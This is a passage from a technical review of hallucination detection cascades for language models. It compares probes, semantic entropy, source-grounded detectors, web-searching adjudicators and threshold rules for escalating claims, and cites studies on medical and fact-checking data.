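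A probe's accuracy also depends on how closely its training data matches the answers it checks. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained probes on two of three question-answering datasets and tested them on the third. The probes performed poorly, with a clearly meaningful result on only one of the three test sets. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on short answers lost about 0.10 AUC on long ones, while probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones. Tests on artificial errors are even less reliable. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, probes reached an AUC of at least 0.997 on HaluEval, whose errors were deliberately generated with a model, but Belikova and Rykov warn that detectors may pick up traces of how such data was made. An operator should train and test a probe on real answers to the kinds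 of prompts its users send.

### Disagreement among sampled answers

A model that knows a fact should state it consistently, while a model that is guessing may give a different answer each time. Semantic entropy turns this idea into a score. To apply it to long answers, Obeso and colleagues cut the text off just before an entity and had the model continue from there ten times. GPT-4.1 then compared the continuations in pairs and grouped any two that implied each other, so that "in 1889" and "the year was 1889" would count as one answer. If p(c) is the share of continuations in group c, the score is

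H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

If all ten continuations mean the same thing, H is 0. If five give one date, three give another and two give a third, H is about 1.03. If all ten differ, H is 2.3.

Semantic entropy needs no training data, but it takes a lot of computation. Each entity requires ten continuations, and grouping them can take 45 pairwise comparisons by another model. Token entropy and perplexity use the probabilities from the original pass, so they need almost no extra computation, and on long answers they did about as well as semantic entropy. On Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity caught 36 percent of false entities at a 10 percent false-positive rate, compared with 27 percent for semantic entropy. Researchers have also trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a single pass, which avoids most of the computation but loses some accuracy.

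Semantic entropy works better on short questions and mathematics than on long answers, probably because such questions have one right answer. A biography could truthfully name any of several cities after "She later worked in." The samples would then disagree even if the model could recount the person's career accurately, and the score would produce a false alarm.

But if the model makes the same mistake every time, writing "Chicago" in all ten samples, H is 0 and the false claim gets the lowest possible score. Cheang and colleagues confirmed that consistency-based methods struggle to separate association-driven errors from correct answers. Belikova and Rykov call consistency only an indirect proxy for factual support. Drawing more samples won't solve this, because they all come from the same model with the same wrong association.

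### Agreement with a supplied source

When an answer is supposed to be based on a document, a database result or a web page, a detector can compare the answer with that source. The comparison doesn't depend on how confident the model was. If the source says Obama was born in Honolulu, the detector can flag "Chicago" as a contradiction. A detector can also check citations against a bibliographic database, and a rule-based lookup may be enough for this.

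vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes HaluGate, a detector for systems in which a language model calls tools such as databases. In its example, a tool reports that the Eiffel Tower was built in 1887–1889 and is 330 metres tall, but the model tells the user that it dates from 1950 and stands 500 metres tall. HaluGate has three steps:

1. A small classifier decides from the user's prompt whether the answer needs fact-checking. Its accuracy was 96.4 percent, and it typically took 12 milliseconds.
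2. If the answer needs checking and a tool has returned data, a second classifier compares the answer with that data and marks unsupported tokens. This typically took 45 milliseconds. Adjacent marked tokens form a span, such as "500 meters".
3. An entailment model compares each span with the data, typically in 18 milliseconds. It classifies the span as contradicted or unverifiable, or else finds that the data supports it, in which case HaluGate drops the flag.

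The whole process typically takes 76 milliseconds, and 99 percent of requests finish within 162 milliseconds. By comparison, vLLM estimates that a GPT-4 check takes two to five seconds.

HaluGate's weak point is its second step, the token classifier, which on its own had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 59 percent. It missed nearly half of the hallucinated tokens, and a third of its flags were false alarms. The entailment model can remove false alarms but can't recover anything the classifier missed. Even if it removed every false alarm and no correct flag, F1 would rise only to about 70 percent. vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the three steps together.

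Detectors can be ranked only on the same data, with the same unit and the same measure, so these numbers don't show that HaluGate is worse than the probes above. A detector similar to HaluGate's token classifier scored an F1 of 79 percent in another study, which judged whole responses instead of tokens. Belikova and Rykov show how much the unit matters with a single prediction whose score ranged from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference marked characters, words, entities or sentences.

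#### Letting an entailment model clear the easy claims

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-stage checker to audit research agents, which are systems that plan a search, read what they find and write a report. For each claim, the checker retrieves the five most relevant passages from the documents, and an entailment model compares the claim with them. If the model finds support with a confidence above 0.99, the claim passes. A language model, DeepSeek-v3.2, judges all the others. This is screening, because the cheap entailment model can clear a claim but cannot reject one.

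Zhan and colleagues compared this cascade with the language model alone on claims from two standard datasets, FEVER (about facts in Wikipedia) and SciFact-Open (about scientific findings).

| | FEVER | SciFact-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Claims tested | 659 | 279 |
| Cleared by the entailment model | 261 (40%) | 111 (40%) |
| Accuracy on the cleared claims | 98.5% | 90.1% |
| Accuracy of the language model alone | 93.3% | 85.9% |
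| Accuracy of the cascade | 94.0% | 86.2% |

The cascade made 40 percent fewer language-model calls with no apparent loss of accuracy. It got only about five more claims right on FEVER and one more on SciFact-Open, so the two methods are best treated as equally accurate. In a separate validation, the complete system was 95.2 percent accurate on FEVER and 87.3 percent accurate on SciFact-Open.

On SciFact-Open, the entailment model cleared 111 claims without sending them to the language model, and 11 of them were unsupported. Overall accuracy didn't suffer, because the language model alone made about as many mistakes on those claims. But it may have made different mistakes, such as rejecting supported claims, which does less harm if the purpose is to catch errors. An operator should therefore measure how many unsupported claims the first stage clears, as well as overall accuracy.

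The confidence threshold has to be very strict. On FEVER, the entailment model was right 86 percent of the time when its confidence was between 0.95 and 0.99, and 68 percent of the time between 0.90 and 0.95, although the lower band contained only 25 claims. The cascade also has to retrieve evidence for every claim before the entailment model can run, so it reduces the number of language-model calls but not the number of searches, which may be the larger expense on the open web.

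#### When the source is missing or wrong

A detector of this kind can't check a claim without a source to compare it with. If a user asks when Einstein was born and the model answers from memory, HaluGate can only mark the response as unverified. The detector also passes claims that repeat an error in the source. That doesn't matter to an operator who wants to know whether a summary matches a contract, but someone checking facts about the world needs a good source first, and finding one is much of what makes the adjudicator expensive.

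### The prompt

HaluGate's first step is the cheapest kind of detector, because it runs before the model has written anything. A request for a poem or for help with code skips the later steps, while a question about a date goes on to them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Semantic Router*, a paper on the larger system that includes HaluGate, give the expected cost per request as

gate cost + share of factual prompts × (span-detector cost + average number of flagged spans × entailment cost)

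Liu and colleagues report that 40 to 60 percent of requests skip the check, which reduces computation in the later steps by about the same proportion. vLLM's post estimates that only about 35 percent of requests are non-factual but claims an efficiency gain of 72.2 percent, which is hard to explain unless the skipped requests are unusually long. Liu and colleagues measured a median of 55 milliseconds for the gate on a data-centre GPU, compared with 12 milliseconds in the post. The gate runs alongside other classifiers, so it may add little waiting time.

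A prompt doesn't always show whether the answer will contain factual claims. A request for a lively blog post about the history of coffee is a creative task, but the result could contain thirty factual claims. An answer to a programming question may describe a function that doesn't exist. The gate's 96.4 percent accuracy is probably a poor guide to how well it handles such cases. Its training examples came from separate collections of factual questions and of stories, code and general instructions, and mixed requests are likely to be harder to classify. If the gate wrongly skips a request, every claim in the answer goes unchecked. It is safer to skip only requests that clearly call for no facts, and to include some of the skipped answers in the audit sample.

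### Does the detector need access to the generator?

Many operators use commercial models whose activations they can't see. Methods based on token probabilities work on these models only if the provider reveals the probabilities. Operators can still use a probe by running the finished text through a second, open-weight model and applying the probe to that model's activations.

Obeso and colleagues trained a probe with adapters on each of five open-weight models and used it to check text by the other four. The AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of what the probe achieved on its own model's text. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B also did almost as well when trained on labelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B as on Mistral's own, so an operator may not have to pay for new labels with every change of model. Running the probe on a second model requires an extra pass over the text, but it keeps the adapters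 from altering the model that writes the answer.

Detection was worse when a small model checked a larger one. All the probes did worse on text by larger models, and probes built on larger models did better overall. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a larger model's text may contain true facts that the smaller model hasn't learned and so can't identify as true. The largest model in their study had 70 billion parameters. Someone using a small open model to check a current frontier model, with no source to consult, should expect a bigger loss than 0.04.

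The second model needs to know less about the facts when it has a source to check the response against. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, gave an "observer" model the source, the question and the finished response. They took the observer's activations from a layer near the middle of the model, averaged them over the response, and trained a logistic regression to predict whether the response contained anything the source didn't support. They trained it on 15,090 responses with human labels and tested it on 2,700 responses by six models, including GPT-4.

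The AUC ranged from 0.88 with a 3-billion-parameter observer to 0.89 with a 14-billion-parameter one. The smallest observer took 60 milliseconds per response and the largest took 198. When Rathmayr and colleagues trained the probe without one of the six models and then tested it on that model, the average change in AUC was close to zero, and they estimated the possible loss at about 0.02. All six models date from 2023, so the test doesn't cover the writing of newer models.

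Simply asking the observer whether the response was supported worked much worse, with AUCs between 0.42 and 0.73. Rathmayr and colleagues tried only one prompt, so a better one might narrow the gap. But Obeso and colleagues experimented much more with prompts and found something similar. When they asked models to judge sentences in their own long answers, the AUC was between 0.58 and 0.68, and training the models for the task hardly helped. A model's activations apparently contain information about errors that is missing from its answers.

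Combining detectors with different signals helped more than using a larger observer. LettuceDetect, a span detector that compares the response with the source, had an AUC of 0.86 by itself. Averaging its score with that of the 14-billion-parameter probe raised the AUC to 0.92, and using the 3-billion-parameter probe instead worked almost as well. The two detectors have different strengths. On summaries, for example, the larger probe had an AUC of 0.84, while LettuceDetect's was only 0.75.

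Rathmayr and colleagues also tried sending only the responses with uncertain LettuceDetect scores to the probe and using the probe's scores for those. This improved the AUC by 0.02 to 0.03 over LettuceDetect alone but lowered the best achievable F1 by 0.03 to 0.04. The two detectors' scores are on different scales, so no single threshold suited the mixed scores. The result suggests that an operator who can run two cheap detectors should run both on every response. It doesn't count against escalating to an adjudicator that returns its own verdict.

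These detectors give one score per response, so the adjudicator would still have to find the unsupported claim. A fixed threshold can also work much less well for models that make fewer errors. Across all test responses, 35 percent contained unsupported content, and the best probe had an F1 of 0.76 at the default threshold of 0.5. For the two models with error rates near 10 percent, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, its F1 at the same threshold was only 0.40. Part of the drop follows from the lower base rate, but the AUC was also lower, at 0.81 and 0.82, so the probe was worse at telling responses with unsupported content from those without it for these two models.

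## How reliable is the expensive adjudicator?

The worked examples assumed an adjudicator that catches 85 percent of false claims and marks 5 percent of true ones as false. Real adjudicators can be much less accurate, often because they retrieve poor evidence rather than because the model misjudges it.

### From an escalated claim to a verdict

An adjudicator may have to restate a claim more specifically before checking it. Extraction usually resolves pronouns, but whether a claim is true can also depend on the date or on which of several people it refers to. "The chancellor resigned in November" may be true of one country and year and false of another. *PASS-FC* (2025), a fact-checking system that searches in several languages, adds details of time and identity to the claim before searching. Tests that removed one part of the system at a time showed that the time details were especially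 important.

The adjudicator then has to search, choose what to read and decide when to stop. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for *HALLUHARD*, a benchmark of conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. A language model writes a query, receives five search results and picks up to two web pages and one PDF to read in full. If it needs more evidence, it refines the query and searches again, up to five times. The system cuts the downloaded text into blocks and keeps the most relevant ones, about 1,500 words in all. A model compares these with the claim and returns a verdict. Claims that it can't settle go to a model that runs its own web searches, so the adjudicator is itself a cascade.

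Reading the full text matters because a search engine returns only short snippets. SAFE, an older and widely used checker, relies on snippets alone, so it can reject a true claim because the supporting sentence is in a footnote, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. In one *HALLUHARD* conversation, a model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of test questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge." The paper it cited is real, but its criteria require answers that don't change over time. A checker that only confirmed the paper exists would have passed the claim.

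Fan and colleagues compared three adjudicators with two human annotators on about 120 claims from ten answers. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5 percent of the time on whether a source supported a claim. The new system matched their consensus on 87.9 percent of claims, an OpenAI model with its own web search matched it on 84.9 percent, and SAFE matched it on 81.8 percent. The OpenAI model cost about three times as much as the new system. The two differed in accuracy by about four claims, so the difference in cost is better supported than the difference in accuracy.

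The adjudicator also needs a rule for when sources disagree, as they may. RealTiCheck, a system for checking recent news claims, marks a claim as supported when a set share of the evidence supports it. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) found that a simple majority often worked worse than a threshold chosen for the purpose. A stricter threshold marks fewer false claims as supported, but also fewer true ones.

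### When the search finds nothing

If a search of the open web finds nothing, the claim is unresolved, not refuted. Yu and colleagues point out that this isn't a favourable verdict either. The available evidence can't settle the claim, but different evidence might.

*Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval Agents* (2025) describes a system that looks a claim up in DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia, and searches the web only if the database doesn't cover it. On claims from the FEVER dataset with a definite answer, the system reached an F1 of 0.93. The researchers also ran it on claims that FEVER labels "not enough information," and it often found evidence that expert annotators confirmed was valid. For those claims, the label meant only that one collection of documents didn't contain enough evidence.

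A search can find nothing for reasons unrelated to whether the claim is true. For example, an answer about programming may define a function and then use it. If the checker searches the web for that function alone, it finds nothing and may report a hallucination, so Fan and colleagues give their judge the whole answer when it contains code. An agent that gives up after one failed search can also mistake a true claim for a hallucination.

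Checkers also count unresolved cases differently, so two checkers could return identical verdicts and still report different recall. In their instructions for legal claims, Fan and colleagues count a citation as a hallucination if it is too vague to identify, but not if a page fails to load. Obeso and colleagues counted every undecided case as a hallucination.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) audited all 606 claims that GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, had flagged as contradicting European guidelines on heart disease. They found that 284 were true hallucinations. They then gave the same claims and guideline passages to a stronger model, GPT-5.4, which labeled each claim supported, refuted or unverifiable. Of the 284 hallucinations, it labeled 234 refuted, 13 supported and 37 unverifiable. It also labeled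 91 of the other claims unverifiable.

| How unverifiable claims count | Claims marked false | Recall on the known hallucinations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As accepted | 383 | 82% | 61% |
| As false | 511 | 95% | 53% |
| Left out of the calculation | 383 | 95% | 61% |

The last row looks best only because it leaves out 128 unresolved claims, including 37 hallucinations. In practice, the system still has to show each of these claims, withhold it or send it to a person. Withholding them may be right for medical advice, while a trivia app could show them with a warning. A recall figure means little without the number of unresolved claims and the rule for counting them.

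### Searching only when the verifier is unsure

An adjudicator can save searches by first using evidence it already has. Vinod (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking*, checks a scientific claim against one supplied document and searches the web only for the parts that remain uncertain. A language model splits the claim into facts of at most 25 words each. The system finds the passage of about 420 characters closest in meaning to each fact, and MiniCheck-7B, a small verification model, estimates the probability p that the passage supports it. The next step depends on p:

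- If p is 0.80 or more, the fact counts as supported.
- If p is 0.25 or less, the fact counts as refuted.
- If p is in between, the system searches trusted sites such as PubMed and the World Health Organization, adds a summary of the results to the passage and runs MiniCheck again.

A second language model combines the facts into a verdict on the whole claim. If the web evidence conflicts with the supplied document, the system leaves the claim undecided instead of overruling the document.

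On 300 biomedical claims, the full system had an F1 of 66.7 percent, compared with 60.7 percent for MiniCheck on whole sentences. F1 fell to 62.0 percent without web search and to 60.3 percent without splitting claims into facts. The largest drop, to 52.1 percent, came from replacing the final language model with a majority vote over the individual facts. A majority vote is probably a poor rule because one false part can make a whole claim false.

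The gains over other systems that search were smaller. GPT-5 Mini with ordinary web search reached 65.8 percent on the same 300 claims, less than one point behind. The lead was 1.2 points on a thousand medical claims and 3.0 points on claims about climate. Vinod reports that only "a minority" of facts needed a search but gives no prices or waiting times. Every claim still needs one language-model call to split it and another to combine the results, so the method reduces only the number of searches.

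The lower threshold also doesn't separate facts that the passage contradicts from facts it doesn't mention, because MiniCheck's score measures support. If a claim says that a drug halves mortality and the supplied abstract discusses only side effects, the score could be below 0.25, and the system would then label the fact refuted without searching. That is acceptable if every claim has to rest on the document. For claims about the world, it would be safer to search whenever the document doesn't mention the fact.

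### Routing by certainty and consistency

An adjudicator without a supplied document can start from what its own model knows. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, use two measures to decide how much to search. The first is certainty:

certainty = |p(true) − p(false)|

Here p(true) and p(false) are the probabilities the model assigns to the answers "true" and "false." If the two most likely answer tokens express the same verdict, certainty is set to 1.

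The second measure is consistency. The model writes several explanations on the assumption that the claim is true and several on the assumption that it is false. An entailment model estimates how strongly the two sets contradict each other, and consistency is 1 minus the average contradiction. A model that knows Australia's capital is Canberra should say so even when the prompt tells it to assume that the capital is Sydney, so its explanations will agree. The two measures give four routes:

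| | Explanations agree | Explanations conflict |
|---|---|---|
| High certainty | Answer without searching | Search for the disputed point |
| Low certainty | Identify the missing fact and search for it | Deep search, with repeated rounds of searching and reasoning |

Wang and colleagues compared this method with FIRE, which decides whether to search by asking the model how confident it is. With GPT-4o, the method raised F1 on false claims from FIRE's 0.66 to 0.76 on HoVER, a dataset whose claims combine several facts, and by 0.04 and 0.05 on two other datasets. It did not improve F1 in every case, and with GPT-4o-mini, for example, F1 on false scientific claims fell from 0.57 to 0.55.

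The improvement was largest for a weak model. On one dataset, GPT-3.5-turbo's F1 on false claims rose from 0.23 to 0.66, while GPT-4.1's rose only from 0.65 to 0.68. Older models may be especially poor at reporting their own confidence. If so, an operator with a current model should expect the smaller gain.

More searching didn't reliably help. Wang and colleagues tried both targeted and deep search on the claims for which only one measure was high. Targeted search scored better in five of six comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.12. They recommend deep search when certainty is low but the explanations agree, but it scored better in that case on only one of three datasets. A broad search may bring in irrelevant material that distracts the model.

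The benchmark results measure accuracy, not cost, and routing itself costs money. With three explanations on each side, the model writes six texts per claim and the entailment model makes 18 comparisons, all before the first search. Routing saves money only if searches are expensive or many claims can skip them.

Claims that skip the search are also the method's main risk. If a model has a firm but false association, such as that Obama was born in Chicago, it may be both certain and consistent, and the system would then accept the error without checking any evidence. In a cascade, the detector has already flagged such a claim, so it seems unwise to let the adjudicator approve it from memory alone.

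### Two tests on medical answers

In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini split the answers into claims and compared each one with five guideline passages. Masimov and colleagues tried four retrieval methods and ran each three times. Depending on the method, only 44.7 to 50.6 percent of the flagged claims were true hallucinations.

Not all the other flags were plain mistakes. Of the 606 flagged claims, 235 agreed with the guidelines, 50 were correct according to another source, and 37 followed a different version of a guideline. A clinician might well want a warning about those 37, and counting them as errors would raise overall precision from 47 to 53 percent.

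To estimate what the verifier missed, a doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five wrong. Three of the five came from a small group of claims that GPT-5.4 had disputed, so the researchers reweighted the result and estimated that 3.2 percent of accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 of 14,274. Since the verifier caught 284 hallucinations, its recall was about 39 percent, less than half the figure in the worked examples. This estimate is rough, and the study's confidence interval implies a recall between 23 and 75 percent.

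The same numbers imply a false-positive rate of only 2.3 percent. Precision was low mainly because about 95 percent of the claims were true.

Masimov and colleagues also report that a single run found 36 to 41 percent of the 59 distinct hallucinations they confirmed, while three runs together found 71 to 80 percent, and they recommend running the check three times. However, each run seems to have started from a newly written answer, so some of the errors a run missed may not have been in the answer it checked. Checking one fixed answer three times might help less.

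Wrong verdicts did the most harm when the system acted on them. GPT-5.4 rewrote flagged claims, and it turned 15 of the 75 distinct claims that the verifier had wrongly flagged from correct statements into errors. Rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors the researchers counted in the final answers. By their count, 1.7 percent of final answers contained a genuine error, but that figure covers only errors the verifier flagged. The doctor's review suggests there was also about one undetected error for every four answers.

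#### The Zanzibar midwifery study

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) used a two-stage checker to help choose a model for an offline medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Three models, each with three prompts, answered 2,989 questions with relevant guideline passages supplied, which produced about 27,000 answers. Lynx-70B, a model built to detect hallucinations, passed or failed each answer. GPT-5 then classified each failed answer as contradicting the passages, adding something unsupported, leaving something out or refusing to help. Only contradictions and unsupported additions counted as hallucinations.

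Ren gives the first stage's precision as 0.36 to 0.57. The range calculated from the paper's counts is higher, 0.47 to 0.93, but either way GPT-5 removed many false alarms. By those counts, Lynx marked about 6 percent of the answers as failures, so GPT-5 had to check about 1,600 answers instead of 27,000.

Another large model, gpt-oss-120b, failed validation for the second stage because it labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations. But in the same study, it was better than GPT-5 at grading medical answers against criteria written by physicians. It agreed with the physicians' consensus 81.6 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for GPT-5, which was too strict. A model's record as a judge in one task is therefore a poor reason to trust it in another.

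The number of hallucinations Lynx missed is much less clear. Ren had GPT-5 re-read 50 answers that Lynx had passed for each combination of model and prompt, then extrapolated to the rest. This raised the estimated hallucination rates from 1–7 percent to 19–96 percent. The largest increase, from 0.97 to 96 percent, was for a large Qwen model with long answers.

Ren's explanation is that GPT-5 counted sound medical advice as unsupported if it wasn't in the three supplied passages, and the paper uses the lower figures. The explanation is plausible, but it means the two stages applied different standards, since GPT-5 rejected additions that Lynx had passed. The cascade's recall can't be calculated until both stages use the same definition of an error. No clinician checked either model's verdicts.

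### A test against professional fact-checkers

Recent claims are harder to adjudicate because the relevant evidence may not exist yet. Arya and colleagues hired seven professional fact-checkers to examine 174 claims less than 24 hours old and compared their verdicts with RealTiCheck's. The claims were possible misinformation in circulation rather than language model output, but the adjudicator's task is much the same.

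When RealTiCheck required 75 percent of the evidence to support a claim, its precision on supported claims was 0.88, meaning the fact-checkers disagreed with about one in eight of the claims it cleared. A threshold of 25 percent balanced precision and recall better, with an F1 of 0.83. F1 reached 0.87 on claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous, so some of the system's apparent errors were on claims the fact-checkers disagreed about among themselves.

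These figures measure how well RealTiCheck recognises supported claims. They don't include its recall on false claims, which the operator of a hallucination checker most needs to know. RealTiCheck also returns only two verdicts, so "not supported" covers both false claims and true ones that no news outlet has reported yet. There could be many such unreported truths among claims that are only a few hours old, so a checker could reasonably mark recent "not supported" claims as unresolved and try again the next day.

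### Which errors does a larger model fix?

The cardiology study comes closest to isolating the effect of a larger model, because GPT-5.4 judged the same claims as GPT-4.1-mini using the same passages. Each judgement cost about 0.7 cents. GPT-5.4 did not repeat 122 of the smaller model's 235 plain mistakes, which suggests that the smaller model made about half of its mistakes by misreading evidence it already had. But GPT-5.4 repeated the other 113 and failed to confirm 50 of the 284 true hallucinations. Precision rose from 47 to 61 percent, so about four in ten of the remaining flags were not true hallucinations.

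Some of those 113 may have been real errors. The doctor confirmed the labels of true hallucinations, but the study doesn't report a similar check of the claims labelled as the verifier's mistakes. GPT-5.4 had also written the original answers, so it may have accepted some of its own errors. But the doctor found five wrong claims among those the verifier had accepted, and GPT-5.4 had refuted three of them and called one unverifiable, so a larger model can catch some errors that a smaller one accepts.

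Better retrieval improved results with the same model. When Masimov and colleagues limited the search to the relevant section of the relevant guideline, GPT-4.1-mini found 47 of the 59 distinct hallucinations instead of 42, and precision rose from 46.8 to 50.6 percent. In benchmark tests of RealTiCheck, keeping only relevant documents improved the score by 14.7 percent. Restricting the search to mainstream news as well raised the improvement to 19.1 percent.

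Small models can do well when the search is good. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) combines live web search with a 4-billion-parameter model. The system plans its queries, summarises what it finds, searches again if necessary and gives a verdict. It was 76.4 percent accurate on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims, which made it more accurate than earlier systems that used GPT-4o or a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. *PASS-FC* also outperformed systems with stronger models. Both comparisons are between whole systems, and a live search may find articles that a fixed collection lacks, so they don't show how much a larger model would add to the same search.

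Catching some errors doesn't require a larger model or more documents. Two thirds of the distinct hallucinations in the cardiology study were wrong numbers or recommendations stated too strongly or too weakly. For example, the verifier accepted a claim that gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute, when the guideline gives 170. Masimov and colleagues estimate that a simple program comparing numbers and recommendation verbs would have caught four of the five errors the doctor found.

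Ren traced 16 supposed hallucinations to pairs of conflicting guideline passages. One guideline puts the start of active labour at 4 centimetres of dilation and another at 5, so a checker can mark an answer wrong for following either one. A better model may detect the conflict, but clinicians have to decide which guideline applies in Zanzibar.

An operator can find out which kind of error is more common by rerunning the adjudicator on a sample of the claims it got wrong, this time with passages chosen by a person. If the verdict becomes correct, retrieval caused the error. If it stays wrong, the operator can try clearer instructions before paying for a larger model.

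## Which items should be escalated, and where should the threshold sit?

An adjudicator call is wasted if the detector's verdict was already right, or if the adjudicator gets the claim wrong too. There are three common ways to choose which claims to escalate:

- **Suspicion:** escalate the claims most likely to be false.
- **Uncertainty:** escalate the claims on which the detector is least sure of its own verdict.
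- **Expected benefit:** escalate the claims on which the adjudicator is most likely to improve the verdict.

Suppose the detector gives three claims a 97, 50 and 10 percent probability of being false, and the operator can send only one to the adjudicator. Ranking by suspicion selects the 97 percent claim, and ranking by uncertainty selects the 50 percent claim. Ranking by expected benefit could select any of the three, because it also depends on whether the adjudicator can settle the claim. If the 50 percent claim concerns an unpublished contract, for instance, a web search won't settle it.

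### What a second opinion is worth

If the adjudicator is equally reliable on every claim, the operator can calculate which claims to escalate. Let p be the probability that a claim is false, M the cost of missing a false claim, A the cost of a false alarm and c the price of a call. As in the earlier examples, the adjudicator has a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. For a claim that the system would otherwise pass, a call gains

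0.85pM − 0.05(1 − p)A − c

The call catches 85 percent of false claims but also creates some new false alarms. For a claim that the system would otherwise mark as false, a call gains

0.95(1 − p)A − 0.15pM − c

because the adjudicator removes 95 percent of the false alarms but wrongly clears 15 percent of the real errors. Setting each gain to zero gives a lower and an upper threshold. At the earlier price of $8.93 per 1,000 claims, they are:

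| Cost of a missed false claim | Cost of a false alarm | Pass if p is below | Mark as false if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.10 | 1.6% | 35% |
| $1 | $1 | 6.5% | 86% |
| $10 | $1 | 0.7% | 38% |

When a missed error is ten times as bad as a false alarm, even a claim that is probably true can deserve an immediate warning, so the claims worth escalating are not centred on a 50 percent probability of being true. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that a two-threshold policy of this kind is generally best.

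An operator who wants evidence for every correction should drop the upper threshold, which turns deferral into screening. The gain from calling the adjudicator then rises steadily with p, so ranking claims by suspicion also ranks them by expected benefit. But this calculation assumes, often wrongly, that the detector's scores are calibrated (about one in ten claims with a score of 0.10 is false) and that the adjudicator is equally reliable on all claims.

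### Escalating the uncertain middle

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, chose items by uncertainty. Their task was to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm, and not to find false claims. They trained a probe on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, using conversations written by GPT-4o, and tested it on six other datasets. The combined system works as follows:

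1. The probe scores every conversation in a batch.
2. The system selects the k percent of conversations whose scores rank closest to the median. If k is 20, these lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles.
3. A language model scores the selected conversations.
4. The final score for each selected conversation is the average of the two scores. The others keep their probe score.

McKenzie and colleagues used the median score because the probe was poorly calibrated and tended to underestimate the stakes, so a score of 0.5 didn't mark the point of greatest uncertainty. An operator can also find the median from recent scores without knowing the right answers.

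At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the best probe caught 43 percent of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55 percent, so neither was good enough to use alone under a strict limit on false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues evaluated combinations of the two by AUC instead, and most combinations scored higher than either monitor alone. A fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters did no better when it read every conversation than when it read only the 40 percent nearest the median probe score and its scores were combined with the probe's.

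They attribute the improvement to the two monitors making different kinds of errors, some of which cancel when the scores are averaged. Even a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model that was less accurate than the probe improved the result. But adding the probe to the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, did not raise peak performance, although the combination came close to that monitor's performance with much less computation. Combining the probe with a prompted 1-billion-parameter model gave much worse results than using the probe alone.

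McKenzie and colleagues also tried sending the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring conversations to the language model. Sending the middle-scoring ones and averaging the scores worked most consistently, but they don't recommend this for deployment, where a high score would be meant to trigger further examination.

The median is an even worse choice for factual claims. Half the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median score fell roughly between the high-stakes and low-stakes groups. When only 5 percent of claims are false, the median claim is one the detector scores as safe. In the thousand-claim example, escalating the 135 most suspicious claims caught 40 of the 50 false ones. The 135 claims nearest the median would rank from 433rd to 567th in suspicion and could include at most the other ten. An operator who wants to escalate uncertain claims should use labelled data to find the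 scores at which the detector is often wrong.

### When is confidence enough?

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best rule for deciding when a cheap classifier should hand an item to an expensive one. The cascade should escalate when

P(expensive model is right) − P(cheap model is right) > c

where c is the price of a call, expressed as the gain in accuracy that would justify it. If the expensive model is right equally often on every item, only the second term varies, and escalating the items with the lowest confidence is optimal. Confidence can also work when the expensive model's accuracy varies, as long as it puts the items in the same order as the full rule.

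Jitkrittum and colleagues used image classifiers to demonstrate three situations where escalating the items the cheap model is least confident about doesn't work well. In one, the expensive model was a specialist that had seen every training picture of a dog but few of anything else. The cheap model was also unsure about many non-dog pictures, and the confidence rule sent them to the specialist, which was worse at classifying them than the cheap model. Similarly, an adjudicator that can consult only cardiology guidelines may be excellent on heart-rate thresholds but useless on drug prices.

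In another experiment, some classes had random labels, so neither model could do better than guess. Low confidence still sent these pictures to the expensive model. The nearest equivalent in fact-checking is a claim that no available evidence can settle. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) separates this uncertainty from the kind that more information would remove. In a simulation where items differed only in how many labels they already had, ranking by total uncertainty achieved only two-thirds of the error reduction possible with the same number of new labels, while ranking by the removable part achieved nearly all of it.

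The third problem was that some classes were rare in the training pictures but as common as the others in the test pictures. The larger model was more accurate on the rare classes, but the smaller model's confidence was a poor guide to which pictures the larger model would classify better. A claim checker could face the same problem if users started asking about obscure subjects.

Confidence can still be a good guide to what to escalate in ordinary conditions. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) used Jev, the cheap commercial model from the earlier price comparison, to judge answers and escalated its uncertain verdicts. On the 3,744 items where Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, Jev was right 94.7 percent of the time and GPT-6 was right 94.4 percent of the time, so escalating those items would not have improved overall accuracy. But when the judges assessed prose without a reference answer, all of them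 were confident even though their accuracy was close to chance.

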